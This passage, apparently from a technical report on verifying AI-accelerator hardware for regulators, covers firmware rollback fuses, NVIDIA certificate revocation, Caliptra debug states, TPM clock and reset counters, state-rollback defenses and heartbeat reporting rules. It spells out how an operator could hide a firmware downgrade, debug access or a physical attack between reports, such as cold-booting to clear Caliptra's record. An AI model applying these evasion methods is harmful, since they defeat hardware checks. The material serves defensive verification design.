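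Fuses can also revoke a signing key, which makes the chip reject everything the manufacturer signed with it. According to the layout that Shen and Qin reconstructed, Milan has revocation fuses for three numbered keys and one custom key, with three copies of each. AMD told Buhren and colleagues that Naples chips could switch to a different key in a similar way. About a year after other researchers had reported flaws to AMD, Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had switched keys. Even revoking the signing key promptly would not have cancelled any endorsement keys that attackers had already copied.

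Old firmware still runs until the fuse is blown, but there are good reasons to delay. Blowing a fuse is permanent, so the operator can't go back if the new firmware turns out to be faulty. For example, NVIDIA warns that version 1.6.0 of the firmware for its HGX Hopper boards, which each carry several GPUs, can make a GPU drop off its connection to the server during start-up in one confidential mode. An operator who met this fault on a new release would want to return to the previous one. Manufacturers also have to consider spare parts and customers who update late, because a chip may fail to start if its fuses require a newer version than the one in its flash memory.

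### Version limits and withdrawn manifests on NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA does not support downgrading HGX Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on its confidential computing products. It doesn't say whether fuses enforce this limit. "Not supported" might mean that the hardware rejects the old firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. A verifier who sees a board return to 1.7.1 needs to know which. If the hardware is built to reject the old firmware, somebody has replaced the board, made a mistake in the records or defeated the protection. If it isn't, the operator may just have ignored NVIDIA's instructions.

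The GPU's claims make this hard to check. They don't include the HGX firmware version, so the verifier needs a separate list of which VBIOS belongs to which HGX release. They also omit the security version number, and the verifier can't tell from a lower VBIOS version whether a security fix is missing.

NVIDIA can also withdraw a firmware version without changing the GPU, by revoking the certificate for that version's manifest. NVIDIA's claims list the certificate as valid, expired, invalid or revoked, and give the reason for any revocation. If the reason is "CERT_HOLD", the verifier also returns a warning. In the certificate standard that most of the internet uses, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can later lift or make permanent. A regulator could reasonably accept a GPU running a version whose certificate is on hold for a few weeks while the operator arranges an update, but not indefinitely.

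Revocation uses up no hardware and applies to every GPU on that version. However, the GPU continues to run the old firmware, and only a verifier that checks the certificate's status will flag it. A nonce in the verifier's status request stops the operator from replaying a reply from before the revocation, and the claims record whether the nonce matched.

### Suspicious versions and their innocent causes

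| Anomaly | Innocent causes | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| A version lower than last month's | A faulty release; an abandoned trial update; a replaced board; on AMD, a reported version that the operator has held back | Did the current version fall as well? Is the chip's identifier the same? Did similar machines go back too? |
| One node behind its fleet | A motherboard whose BIOS update came later; no restart since the update; a recent repair | Which BIOS versions has the manufacturer released? When did the node last restart? |
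| A revoked or held manifest | The manufacturer withdrew a version that the operator had installed in good faith | Did the operator install it before or after the revocation? |

Timing often distinguishes these explanations from tampering. A GPU that was already running a version when NVIDIA revoked it needs an update, but a move from a valid version to a revoked one should be investigated, because an honest operator has little reason to make that change. On AMD machines, the reported version should be held back for only days or weeks. AMD lets customers download certificates for version numbers it hasn't released yet, so waiting for certificates is a weak explanation for a delay of several months.

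A faulty release would also tend to affect many machines of the same model, while an attacker might need to roll back only one. An operator could roll back the whole fleet to disguise an attack, but would then have to name a fault that the manufacturer could confirm or deny.

### Restoring the new version before the next report

The simplest way to hide a downgrade is to undo it before the next report, just as an operator could switch an NVIDIA GPU's confidential mode off and on between checks. If the verifier requests a report while the old firmware is running, the chip can't sign as the newer version unless its root secret has leaked. The operator must either send a report with the older version number or fail to answer.

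The attacker's gain from running old firmware depends on how the keys are designed. On Naples, running old firmware for a few minutes was enough to copy a key that worked for every version. If the keys are versioned and the root secret hasn't leaked, the attacker gets only old keys, which are useless when a strict minimum version is enforced. The old firmware can still cause harm while it runs, for example by disabling a limit on what the chip may do.

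For each virtual machine, AMD's firmware stores the firmware version that was current when that machine started. This could expose an operator who starts a virtual machine on old firmware and then updates the firmware while the machine runs, but it doesn't show what firmware was loaded before the machine started. A record of all firmware loaded since power-on would cover more, although switching the chip off would erase it. A permanent count of restarts would survive a power-off, provided the attacker couldn't restore the count to an earlier value.

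Of these measures, only anti-rollback fuses stop the old firmware from starting, and they work only once blown. A regulator could require the fuses to be blown within, say, 90 days of a serious security fix, which would leave some time for faults in the new release to appear. Until the deadline, an operator could still downgrade the chip after one report and restore it before the next.

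## Caliptra's record of debug access and lifecycle state

Most chips have a debug port so that the manufacturer's engineers can diagnose a chip that has stopped working. Through it, they can pause the processors, read memory and change settings. An attacker who can open this port gets direct control over whatever the chip is running, and so has little need for old firmware with a known flaw. Manufacturers normally lock the port before they sell the chip, and an attestation report can show whether it is still locked.

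Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that manufacturers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips. It stores measurements and signs reports. Its specification, *Caliptra*, published by the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance, explains what happens to a chip's keys when somebody opens the debug port. NVIDIA's list of GPU claims does not cover this.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

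Microsoft, Google and AMD announced Caliptra in 2022, and NVIDIA joined later. In its report on the launch, *Caliptra*, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in every compute, networking and storage-controller chip they buy for their data centres. The four companies make up the committee that decides major technical questions, according to CHIPS Alliance's presentation *Caliptra* (2025).

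It isn't clear which accelerators contain Caliptra in 2026. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* describes cloud providers as increasingly embedding it, and Axiado has built it into a server control chip, which is not an accelerator. When AMD (2026) launched its MI400 GPUs, it mentioned secure boot and hardware-based protections but not Caliptra. The omission is weak evidence that the GPUs lack it, because launch announcements leave out most details. A company's seat on the committee doesn't prove that its GPUs contain Caliptra, so a verifier should ask the manufacturer which version, if any, is in a particular GPU.

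### Lifecycle states and the debug lock

Caliptra has three lifecycle states: unprovisioned, when the chip's fuses are blank; manufacturing, when the factory programs them; and production, when all of Caliptra's factory fuses are set. The surrounding chip also has an end-of-life state, in which it never starts Caliptra.

A separate bit records whether the debug port is locked. CHIPS Alliance combines it with the lifecycle state in a three-bit code and defines four of the eight possible values:

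| Code | Debug port | Lifecycle state | Secret that the chip uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Open | Unprovisioned | Debug value |
| 101 | Locked | Manufacturing | The chip's own |
| 111 | Locked | Production | The chip's own |
| 011 | Open | Production | Debug value |

An engineer can open the debug port on a production chip without powering off the chip, but Caliptra erases its secrets first. Locking the port again requires a cold boot (starting the chip from power-off).

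The lifecycle state should only move forward. In one Caliptra configuration, two fuses store it as 00 for unprovisioned, 01 for manufacturing and 11 for production. A blown fuse can't go back to 0, so a production chip can't legitimately return to the manufacturing state. If a chip's reports showed production last month and manufacturing this month, somebody may have replaced the chip or disturbed the signal that carries the state. CHIPS Alliance lists such a disturbance as an attack that doesn't require an expert.

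The specification is unfinished, and it contradicts itself on two points that affect a verifier. First, for a production chip with an open port, one sentence puts the device secret "in production state", while the next lines replace it with a well-known debug value. The debug value is more likely, because the rest of the document requires Caliptra to clear its secrets before the port opens. Second, the definitions class the four undefined codes as insecure, but a note under the table of states treats them as secure. One of these codes, 001, would mean a chip in manufacturing with its port open, which nobody should treat as secure. A verifier would need to ask the manufacturer how the finished chip behaves in both cases.

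### Why an open port changes the signature

Each chip has a unique device secret. The fuses hold an encrypted seed for it, which only Caliptra's hardware can decrypt. At a cold boot, the hardware recovers the secret, derives the chip's identity key from it and clears the secret. At the factory, the manufacturer certifies the identity key. That key signs a certificate for a second identity key, which signs one for the first piece of updatable firmware, and the chain continues to the key that signs reports.

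The debug state enters this chain at the first updatable firmware. In simplified form, Caliptra calculates that firmware's secret as

$$C = \mathrm{HMAC}(L,\; s \parallel H(F))$$

where HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, $L$ is a secret that descends from the device secret, $s$ is the lifecycle and debug state, and $H(F)$ is the hash of the firmware. Opening the port changes $s$. It also changes $L$, because the device secret reverts to the debug value. Either change alone would produce a different key.

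Suppose an operator opens the debug port at noon and the verifier sends a nonce at one o'clock. The server can resend the certificates it saved that morning, but Caliptra has erased the matching private keys, so the chip can't use them to sign the new nonce. The chip could derive new keys from the debug value, but the manufacturer has never certified those keys. Because the debug value is well known, a signature made with them wouldn't show which chip it came from. The verifier therefore gets either an invalid certificate chain or no answer.

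At six o'clock the operator locks the port with a cold boot. Caliptra reads the real device secret from the fuses again. If the firmware is the same as in the morning, Caliptra derives the same keys and the next report passes. Caliptra keeps no state of its own through a cold boot, so this report doesn't show that the port was open in the afternoon. The verifier's only evidence is the missed request at one o'clock and any sign that the chip restarted.

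The protection also fails if somebody copied the device secret before the chip arrived. As a partial remedy, CHIPS Alliance lets a new owner program extra random data into fuses, which Caliptra mixes into the second identity key. Someone who has only the original secret can't derive the new key. There are two slots for this data, so an owner can do this at most twice.

A regulator could insist on programming a slot during installation and registering the resulting key. This only works if nobody can later extract the data programmed into the slot. That is a reasonable assumption if the thief was in the supply chain, but less reasonable if the suspect is the operator, who has the chip for years.

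### What the certificates contain

Caliptra's read-only boot code also records the state in the certificate for the first updatable firmware. The certificate has three warning flags: NOT_CONFIGURED for an unprovisioned chip, NOT_SECURE for one in manufacturing, and DEBUG for one whose debug port is open.

The DEBUG flag is less useful to a remote verifier than it appears, because a chip with an open debug port signs this certificate with a key derived from the debug value. A verifier who checks the certificate chain properly will therefore reject the certificate whatever its flags are. The flag may still help an engineer find out why the check failed.

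NOT_SECURE is different because a chip in the manufacturing state uses its own secret as long as the debug port is locked, so its certificates can be valid and still carry the flag. The flag would reveal a chip that left the factory before the manufacturer had finished with it, whether through carelessness or because somebody wanted the extra access. In that state, an engineer can interrupt Caliptra's processor through the debug connection, which isn't possible in production.

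The same certificate includes a hash of the lifecycle state, the debug state and several other settings, such as whether Caliptra's protection against rollback to old firmware is disabled. Three lifecycle states, two debug states and two rollback protection settings give only 12 combinations, so a verifier who knows the remaining values can work out these settings by hashing all 12 and seeing which one matches. This is much harder with NVIDIA's unlabelled GPU records.

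These records describe Caliptra, which should occupy less than a square millimetre of a large chip, and an accelerator's main processors may have debug access of their own. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to enter an insecure state whenever the surrounding chip enters a debug state, but the chip's manufacturer has to build that connection. The manufacturer can also translate Caliptra's debug levels into its own policies. A verifier therefore needs to know which kinds of access to the accelerator make Caliptra clear its keys. If a manufacturer allowed some limited form of debugging without triggering Caliptra's insecure state, an operator could use it and still send a valid report.

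### Firmware swapped and swapped back

Caliptra can also record firmware that somebody loads between two reports and then removes. Data centres often update firmware without restarting the machine, because restarts interrupt customers. Caliptra supports such updates for its own runtime firmware. It keeps a current record of only the firmware that is running and a cumulative record of everything loaded since the last cold boot.

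Suppose version A is sound and version B is an official release with a known flaw, but with a security version number that the chip still accepts. Let $a$ and $b$ be their hashes. When the chip boots version A, both records contain

$$H(R_0 \parallel a)$$

where $R_0$ is the register's starting value. The operator then loads B, exploits the flaw and loads A again. The current record returns to its earlier value, but the cumulative record is now

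$$H(H(H(R_0 \parallel a) \parallel b) \parallel a).$$

To interpret this value, the verifier needs a log of the updates, which the operator's server can store. The verifier repeats the calculation with the log's entries and compares the result with the signed value. If the operator deletes the entry for B, the two won't match.

CHIPS Alliance explains why B can't hide that it ran. While it runs, B could alter measurements kept in ordinary memory, but it can't remove an entry from the cumulative register. When A runs again, it reads the register and includes the value in the certificate for the key that signs the report. If B is still running, its own certificate shows that. The chip also derives the signing key partly from the record, so a chip that went from A to B and back signs with a different key from one that stayed on A.

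This argument depends on A putting the correct value in the certificate. An attacker who exploited a bug in A while it was running could probably make it put in a false one.

In a data centre that updates without restarts, most chips would show a difference between the two records after the first update, so a difference isn't suspicious in itself. The verifier should compare the log with the updates that the manufacturer released and the operator announced. Going back to an older version for ten minutes is much harder to explain than moving to a newer one.

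A cold boot defeats the method. An operator could store B in flash memory, cold-boot the chip, use it, then store A and cold-boot it again. Both records would then contain only A. The cumulative record still makes a secret swap harder, because the operator has to take the accelerator out of service for two cold boots instead of changing the firmware while it runs.

Most of an accelerator's firmware runs outside Caliptra, on the chip's other processors. CHIPS Alliance requires a similar record for each of these components, along with a count of the component's restarts and firmware changes. In its example, a component boots version A, restarts once, moves to version B and restarts twice. The count is then 4, and the record covers the sequence A, A, B, B, B. The verifier's log needs only two entries, A at count 0 and B at count 2, because the verifier can work out the restarts from the count.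 The count resets to 0 at a cold boot.

The reliability of these records depends on how the manufacturer uses Caliptra. In passive mode, the surrounding chip measures its own firmware and sends the results to Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat but lists no countermeasure. In subsystem mode, Caliptra's firmware checks each image against an approved list before letting it run. An attacker who controls the accelerator's firmware would find it harder to falsify the records in this mode.

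### Debug flags at NVIDIA, Intel and AMD

NVIDIA reports the GPU's debug status in the "dbgstat" claim, which is either "enabled" or "disabled". Its documentation doesn't define which debug facilities this covers, or whether enabling them changes the attestation key. If the key stays the same, the claim matters a great deal, because a GPU with debugging enabled could still produce a valid signature. NVIDIA's list of claims also doesn't specify whether "enabled" makes the overall result fail, so a verifier should check "dbgstat" separately. The version 1.0 claims from NVIDIA's local verifier don't include it.

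Intel and AMD use debug flags in their CPU attestation for a different purpose. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program, called an enclave, from the rest of the machine. An enclave's report includes a flag that shows whether the enclave started in debug mode, which lets a debugger read its memory. AMD's SEV-SNP reports include a similar setting in the policy for each confidential virtual machine. Developers use these modes to test software, and customers check the flags to avoid sending secrets to a test version. Neither flag describes the hardware debug port, so an operator could in principle open that port while every enclave and virtual machine on the processor reported that debugging was off.

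People can get hardware debug access without the manufacturer's permission. Security researchers Mark Ermolov, Maxim Goryachy and Dmitry Sklyarov used a flaw in Intel's Management Engine, a small processor that runs alongside the main one, to reach a privileged debug mode called Red Unlock on some low-power Intel chips. They used this mode to extract the key that decrypts Intel's microcode updates.

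Their result rules out the assumption that a debug mode is safe because only the manufacturer can enter it. It doesn't show whether a remote verifier would notice that a chip was in that mode. To test that, a researcher would request a report from a chip, put the same chip into Red Unlock, and request another report with a fresh nonce. If the second report also passed, the chip would have kept its production keys while unlocked. Caliptra's specification is meant to prevent this, and the same test on a finished accelerator would show whether its manufacturer had followed it.

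### Innocent causes and attacks that leave no flag

There are few reasons for a healthy production chip to show an open debug port. The main one is repair, when the manufacturer examines a faulty chip that a customer has returned. Engineers also use open chips to test new firmware, and CHIPS Alliance leaves the settings of Caliptra's random-number source adjustable in debug mode so that engineers can study how it behaves. Open ports are normal in the factory. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, which describes another open-source root of trust, includes states with debugging on for manufacturing and production tests, and locked states that protect chips in transit between those stages.

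Retirement is a less obvious cause. An owner disposing of a chip may want to destroy its secrets by setting all the fuses that hold them to 1. On chips whose manufacturers seek a particular US government security certification, CHIPS Alliance requires that this step also put Caliptra into the debug-unlocked state. Such a chip can never again sign with its production identity, so it shouldn't reappear in a working cluster.

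All of these should leave records outside the chip, such as a repair ticket, a delivery to a laboratory or a disposal certificate. A verifier can also check where the chip is. An open port needs no explanation on a repair bench, but it does in a production cluster, because the operator of a rented GPU rarely needs to inspect its registers. If the manufacturer has to authorize opening the port, it may have a record that the operator can't edit.

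An enabled debug flag in a validly signed report is among the strongest signs of tampering a chip can produce, and is probably worth an inspection even if it appears only once. An invalid certificate chain or a missing answer is much weaker evidence, because ordinary faults also cause both. With Caliptra, debug access mostly shows up as one of these two weaker signs.

Laboratory attacks that probe or photograph a chip's circuits, or infer keys from its power draw, never use the debug port, so the port stays locked. CHIPS Alliance's threat model for Caliptra excludes every attack that involves removing the package lid. CHIPS Alliance still asks manufacturers to shield the fuses so well that reading them destroys the chip, and the evidence of tampering would then be the chip's failure to return. If an attacker used a well-timed fault to open the port without changing the state that Caliptra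 receives, the chip would keep its production keys and sign a report showing the port as locked.

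## The TPM's signed counters, state rollback and reporting gaps

NVIDIA's list of GPU claims includes neither a reset count nor a clock, and Caliptra's records begin again after every cold boot. But most servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that signs both a reset count and a clock reading. A TPM depends on other components for its measurements of firmware, but it counts its own restarts and runs its own clock. An operator can edit a server's logs without changing the TPM's count or clock.

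### Four fields in every quote

A TPM's attestation report, called a quote, contains a hash of selected measurement registers, the verifier's nonce and clock information. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) specifies how the module behaves. The group has since published newer editions, most recently in March 2026, and the modules in a large fleet may follow different editions.

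wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO*, a page of documentation from a maker of security software, lists four fields in the clock block:

| Field | Size | Meaning | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| clock | 64 bits | Milliseconds for which the module has had power | Advances under power and stops without it |
| resetCount | 32 bits | Ordinary starts | Rises by one at each power-on or reboot |
| restartCount | 32 bits | Returns from sleep or hibernation | Rises by one at each return; goes to zero at the next ordinary start |
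| safe | Yes or no | Whether the clock is certain to be later than every value it has shown before | Becomes "no" after a sudden loss of power |

The safe flag exists because the TPM can't write to its permanent memory every millisecond. It saves the clock at intervals of up to about 70 minutes. In an orderly shutdown, the server's software signals the TPM to save its data first. If the power fails without that signal, the clock resumes from the last saved value and may repeat times the TPM has already signed. The copy of the TPM's reference code in Android's source repository sets the flag to "no" in this case. The flag returns to "yes" at the next scheduled save.

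Clearing the TPM sets the clock and both counts to zero. This requires either the lockout authorization, which is separate from the owner's, or the platform authorization, which the server's start-up firmware normally controls. The owner can move the clock forward, but not back. For some signing keys, the TPM adds a fixed secret offset to the two counts to protect the user's privacy. The difference in each count between two quotes is still correct if the same key signed both.

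### Ten missing hours

Suppose a verifier receives one quote at noon on Monday and another at noon on Tuesday. The clock has advanced by 50,400,000 milliseconds, or 14 hours, and resetCount has risen by one. The verifier's own clock has advanced by 24 hours, so the TPM was without power for

$$86{,}400{,}000 - 50{,}400{,}000 = 36{,}000{,}000 \text{ ms} = 10 \text{ hours}.$$

If the power failed suddenly, the TPM may have lost up to 70 minutes of clock time, so the true outage could have been as short as 8 hours and 50 minutes. Clock skew, the rate at which a clock runs fast or slow, also adds error, but the verifier can estimate it from days without a restart.

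The two quotes don't show when the outage happened, but the verifier can ask for a second kind of signed statement that includes the time since the TPM last powered on. If this value is 12 hours at noon on Tuesday, the power came back at midnight. Since resetCount rose only once, there was a single outage, and it began at about 2 p.m. on Monday.

The verifier can compare these times with the operator's maintenance log. An entry for a failed power supply, replaced between 2 p.m. and midnight, would match the times, but a 20-minute firmware update would leave more than nine and a half hours unexplained.

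A contradiction between the operator's log and the quotes is stronger evidence than a match, because the operator writes the log and can read the quotes. A dishonest operator could therefore invent a repair of the right length. A regulator could make this harder by requiring notice of planned work before it starts. For unplanned work, it could ask for records that other people hold, such as the supplier's receipt for the new part.

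Other combinations of the fields have different explanations:

| Change over 24 hours | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Clock up 24 hours, no restarts | The TPM had power throughout |
| Clock up 24 hours, resetCount up one | A reboot without loss of power, or an outage after which the owner moved the clock forward |
| Clock up 14 hours, resetCount up four | Several outages adding up to 10 hours, or one outage and three reboots |
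| Clock up 14 hours, neither count changed | A faulty TPM or a forged quote, because a TPM can't lose power without starting again |
| Clock and resetCount both far lower | Somebody cleared the module, or the quote came from a different one |

The second row is a serious weakness. An operator who restores power after ten hours and moves the clock forward by ten hours makes the outage look like a quick reboot. The time since power-on would still be 12 hours, but this shows only that the outage ended at midnight. It could have lasted anywhere from a few seconds to 12 hours. A regulator could insist on controlling the owner's authorization, but the server's start-up firmware can also move the clock. The reset count is better evidence than the length of the outage, because the only way to lower it is to clear the module.

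### A record of the server, not the GPU

The TPM belongs to the host, and its counters track the host's power events. For example, switching a GPU's confidential computing mode off and on resets the GPU but doesn't have to restart the server, and without a restart the TPM's counts stay the same.

The TPM's records also show little about whether a GPU has been removed. A technician would normally turn the server off to take one out, so the TPM would record an outage. But the removal might take only half an hour, and the server could then run for two weeks with an empty slot while the TPM's clock advanced normally. The outage shows only that somebody had an opportunity to remove a GPU. To find out whether anybody did, the verifier has to request a report from each GPU and check its unique identifier.

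The counters may also be an unreliable record of when the server was on. Some motherboards may keep the TPM running on standby power while the server is off but still plugged in, so the clock would show no gap even if the server was off all weekend. On other boards the TPM is a small plug-in module, and an operator could move it to a second machine and keep it running there. The verifier can check whether the TPM runs on standby power with a simple test on a spare server, but needs an inspection to rule out a moved module.

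The switch trays that connect the GPUs in an NVIDIA GB200 rack also have TPMs. Each tray has its own small computer, and according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, the TPM on that computer signs quotes that cover the bootloaders of the tray's operating system and some of its start-up settings. Four other parts of the tray, including the switch chip's firmware, have separate roots of trust and produce reports in the same format as the GPUs' reports. One of NVIDIA's interfaces for requesting these reports lets the verifier omit the nonce, in which case the tray's management controller generates one, so a regulator should always supply its own.

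A restart of the tray would show up in its TPM's counts, but those counts don't describe individual GPUs. NVIDIA can't publish a correct reset count for a tray as it publishes a correct hash. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* contains only register values that are the same on every machine, so the verifier has to save each tray's earlier quotes and compare them itself.

### Counters that never go down

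Besides the clock fields, a TPM can hold general-purpose monotonic counters. Each is a 64-bit number that software can increase by one but never lower. A device or program can use one to number its saved data, firmware updates or reports.

An operator can't roll back a counter by deleting it and creating a new one with the same name, because the Trusted Computing Group requires the TPM to store the highest value that any deleted counter reached. A new counter starts above that value, so if an operator deletes a counter at 5,000, its replacement can't start at 12.

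Frequent updates would wear out the TPM's permanent memory, so the specification also allows a hybrid counter, which keeps its current value in ordinary memory and saves it only periodically. In the group's example, the TPM saves the count whenever it reaches a multiple of 4,096. If the power fails between saves, the TPM has no record of the last value, so it restarts the counter at the highest value it could have reached. A counter with a saved value of 95,137 restarts at 98,303, one below the next multiple of 4,096.

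The counter's jump of 3,166 numbers is harmless. A verifier who uses hybrid counters to number reports has to expect such jumps after a restart, and can check that the reset count rose each time. A jump that large without a restart is harder to explain, because someone or something must have incremented the counter thousands of times.

### Rolling back saved state

An accelerator has far more data to save than a TPM can hold, so it usually saves the data in flash memory or on a disk. This allows state rollback, in which an attacker replaces the saved data with an earlier, genuine copy. For example, a controller on the accelerator's board might count restarts and save the count in flash. If an attacker restores last month's copy of the flash, the controller will sign last month's count. Encrypting or signing the data doesn't prevent this, because the old copy has a valid signature too.

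Parno, Lorch and colleagues explain in *Memoir* (2011) why a monotonic counter alone is a poor defense against rollback. The program stores the counter's value with its data and, on starting, checks that the stored value matches the counter, which catches an old copy. But if the machine crashes after increasing the counter and before saving the new data, the stored value will be too low and the program can never start again. Letting the program repeat its last step after a crash fixes this, but an attacker can then cause a crash on purpose and give the program a different input. For instance, an attacker could guess a password, see that it was wrong, crash the machine and guess again without the failed attempt being counted.

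*Memoir* allows the program to repeat a step, but only with the same input. In simplified form, the TPM's protected memory holds a running hash of every request so far, updated in the same way as the record of a measured boot. The server saves each request to disk before the program handles it. If the machine crashes, the program accepts the older data only if it comes with a request that produces the hash in the TPM. Parno and colleagues also require the program to be deterministic, so that repeating a request always gives the same result and an attacker learns nothing from it.

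*Memoir* assumes that the attacker controls the disk, the power and all the ordinary software, as a dishonest operator would. It also assumes that the program and the layer isolating it have no bugs, and that the attacker can't read the machine's memory or processor registers with laboratory equipment. Its protection added 76 milliseconds to each request. The permanent memory in TPMs of the time could survive only about 100,000 writes, so one write per second would have worn it out in 28 hours. A second version of *Memoir* writes to this memory only twice per restart and saves 17 milliseconds per request, but it needs a backup power supply because it can't recover from a sudden power failure.

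Later designs use other machines in place of the TPM's slow memory. In ROTE, a 2017 design for Intel's SGX, protected programs on several servers store one another's latest counter values, so an attacker would have to reset all the servers in the group, not just restore one server's disk. Nimble, a 2023 cloud service, keeps an append-only record of the latest version of each piece of data and runs copies of a small trusted program that confirms that the record is current. Both designs require messages over the network and enough working machines to answer them. They also depend on the processors' protection against the host, which attackers have already broken on Milan chips, for example. If an operator owned the whole group, a regulator would want to run some of the machines itself.

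*Ariadne*, by Strackx and Piessens, requires a program that restarts to either recover the last data it saved or stop when it detects tampering. All these designs face the same requirement. Stopping is disruptive in a cluster that crashes often, so a manufacturer might be tempted to let the device continue with whatever data it finds. An attacker could then restore old data without any sign of tampering.

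### Which counts an attacker can restore

The difficulty of restoring a count depends mainly on where it is:

| Location of the count | Can the operator restore an earlier value? | Effect of a crash or power failure |
|---|---|---|
| A file on the server | Yes, from a backup | The latest entries may be missing |
| Flash memory on the accelerator's board | Yes, with access to the flash, unless the device checks a protected counter elsewhere | Usually none, though an interrupted save can damage the data |
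| Fuses in the chip | No practical way | None |
| A separate TPM chip | Only by attacking the chip; clearing or replacing it leaves a trace | The clock may fall back and hybrid counters jump forward |

Most of the counts that a GPU stores on its board, such as lifetime memory errors, are in the second row. They are still useful, because an attacker has to know about them and restore them all to consistent values.

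Some servers run the TPM as firmware on the CPU instead of on a separate chip, and store its data in the motherboard's flash. Cloud machines often have a virtual TPM, which is software run by the cloud company. Its counters describe the virtual machine, not the hardware underneath. In both cases the counters might be open to rollback, so a verifier should find out which kind of TPM signed the quote before relying on them.

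A dead battery has no effect on a TPM chip's saved counters, which are stored in memory that needs no power. But it can affect the server's calendar clock, which runs on a small battery when the server is unplugged. The server may then start with a date years in the past, and its log will contradict the TPM even though nobody has tampered with anything. If a device stores its counts in battery-powered memory, they disappear when the battery dies, and the verifier can't tell whether somebody wiped them deliberately.

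### Heartbeats between devices

A physical attack can defeat all of these protections, because somebody who extracted the TPM's signing key could forge the record to hide the ten missing hours. But the device can't respond to the verifier while it is disassembled, so several research groups have proposed treating a failure to respond as the sign of tampering.

Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, in *DARPA* (2016), proposed one of these schemes for networks of small devices in factories and office buildings. The name stands for Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks and is unrelated to the US defence agency. Each device broadcasts a signed and timestamped message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and every other device records it. To hide the capture of a device, an attacker would have to change the records on every device that noticed its absence before the verifier collects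 them. The scheme works as long as the attacker has left at least one device alone.

This condition is hard to meet if the suspect is the operator, who has physical access to every accelerator in the building. The regulator would need to put at least one device of its own on the network, preferably in a sealed enclosure.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that malware could defeat the scheme by slowing the clocks on the remaining devices, so that those devices would still accept a heartbeat from the captured device when it returned. The scheme therefore requires each device to have a clock that no software can change. A TPM's clock wouldn't qualify, because its owner can move it forward.

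The number of messages is also a problem because it grows with the square of the number of devices. In simulations with slow wireless links, one round for 1,000 devices took about 13 seconds. *SCAPI*, by Kohnhäuser, Büscher and colleagues (2017), offers a scheme in which the number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of devices. The same team's preprint, *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017), describes how it works. A leader device regularly creates a new secret key and passes it to its neighbours, which pass it on. To receive the new key, a device must prove that it has the current one. A device that misses a round can't prove this in the next, so it remains locked out. However, the verifier can identify the captured devices only if more than half of the network is healthy.

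Locking a GPU out of the network is harsh if it was only off for an ordinary repair. A trusted party would have to readmit it, and when repairs are frequent, an operator could get a tampered GPU readmitted along with the untampered ones.

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) cites seven works that detect physical attacks by assuming the attacker must take a device offline for some minimum time. Ibrahim and colleagues put this time at several hours to weeks for attacks that open the chip's package. They exclude attacks that can be done with the device online, such as inferring a key from its power draw while it runs.

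### How often a device must report

The assumption leads to a simple rule about how often a device must report. Let $R$ be the time between scheduled reports, $G$ the grace period before a late report raises an alarm, and $A$ the minimum time offline that an attack needs. The attacker's best plan is to disconnect the device immediately after it answers a request. The next report is due after $R$, and the alarm comes after $R + G$. If the device returns before then and sends a valid report, the verifier sees nothing worse than a late answer. To catch every attack of this kind, the verifier therefore needs

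$$R + G < A.$$

Suppose the attack takes at least eight hours. Hourly reports with a two-hour grace period allow an absence of at most three hours, so the verifier would detect it. Daily reports would be too infrequent even with no grace period. In the earlier example, the server was off for ten hours and missed neither of its daily quotes. The verifier detected the outage only because the TPM's counters were accurate, and an attacker who had used those ten hours to extract the key could have falsified them to show an uninterrupted day.

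Ibrahim and colleagues derive a similar rule for devices that send heartbeats by their own clocks:

$$R + m + 2d < A$$

where $m$ is the longest message delay and $d$ is the largest difference between any two clocks. The difference counts twice because a device can send its last heartbeat early by one clock and its next one late by another. When the verifier requests each report with a fresh nonce, only its own clock matters and $d$ drops out. The message delay becomes part of the grace period.

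The scheme with changing keys needs more frequent rounds, with $R$ no more than half of $A$. Each device holds the current key and the next one, so a device captured in round 5 could reveal the key for round 6. Kohnhäuser and colleagues therefore require rounds short enough that an attack takes at least two full rounds. An attack that starts in round 5 then can't finish before round 7, when both keys are out of date. For the eight-hour attack, the network would need a new key at least every four hours.

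The weak point in all three rules is $A$, because nobody can measure the shortest possible attack. A laboratory that has practised on spare chips may need far less time than published attacks took. An attacker might also divide the work into several short absences, for example removing the package lid one day and probing the circuits another. The rules assume a single unbroken absence, so a verifier should also add up each device's absences over months. A chip that disappears for two hours every Sunday would never break a three-hour limit, but the verifier should ask why it disappears. For some attacks, $A$ is effectively zero. The software attack on AMD's Milan chips, for instance, doesn't require unplugging the server.

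A short limit also produces more false alarms. Many would come in groups, because a failed network switch cuts off every server behind it at once. A single GPU that stops reporting while the rest of its server continues is more suspicious, because a network fault would have affected the other GPUs too.

The rules also need to specify what happens after a missed report. If the only response is another request, the operator can return the device a day later with a plausible excuse and a clean quote. Baker and colleagues note that a party might refuse to cooperate in order to hide a violation, and that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a violation, much as nuclear inspectors can presume the worst when a state blocks them. Treating every missed report as a violation would be too strict for hardware that fails regularly. A fairer rule would allow the gap but keep the device out of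 service until someone has inspected it, because a quote made afterward can't show that the signing key stayed secret.

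## Two clock-skew experiments and what a drifting clock reveals

Clock skew, which was only a small error in the calculation of the TPM's ten missing hours, also carries information about the hardware, because no two oscillators run at exactly the same speed. A verifier who tracks a device's clock for long enough can tell whether the device still has the same oscillator, and sometimes whether it has warmed up or cooled down.

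Most computer clocks start with a quartz crystal that vibrates at a nearly constant frequency. A counter adds up the vibrations, and software divides the total by the crystal's nominal frequency $f$ to get the time. If the counter shows $C(t)$ at true time $t$, the clock's offset and skew are

$$o(t) = \frac{C(t)}{f} - t, \qquad s(t) = \frac{do}{dt}.$$

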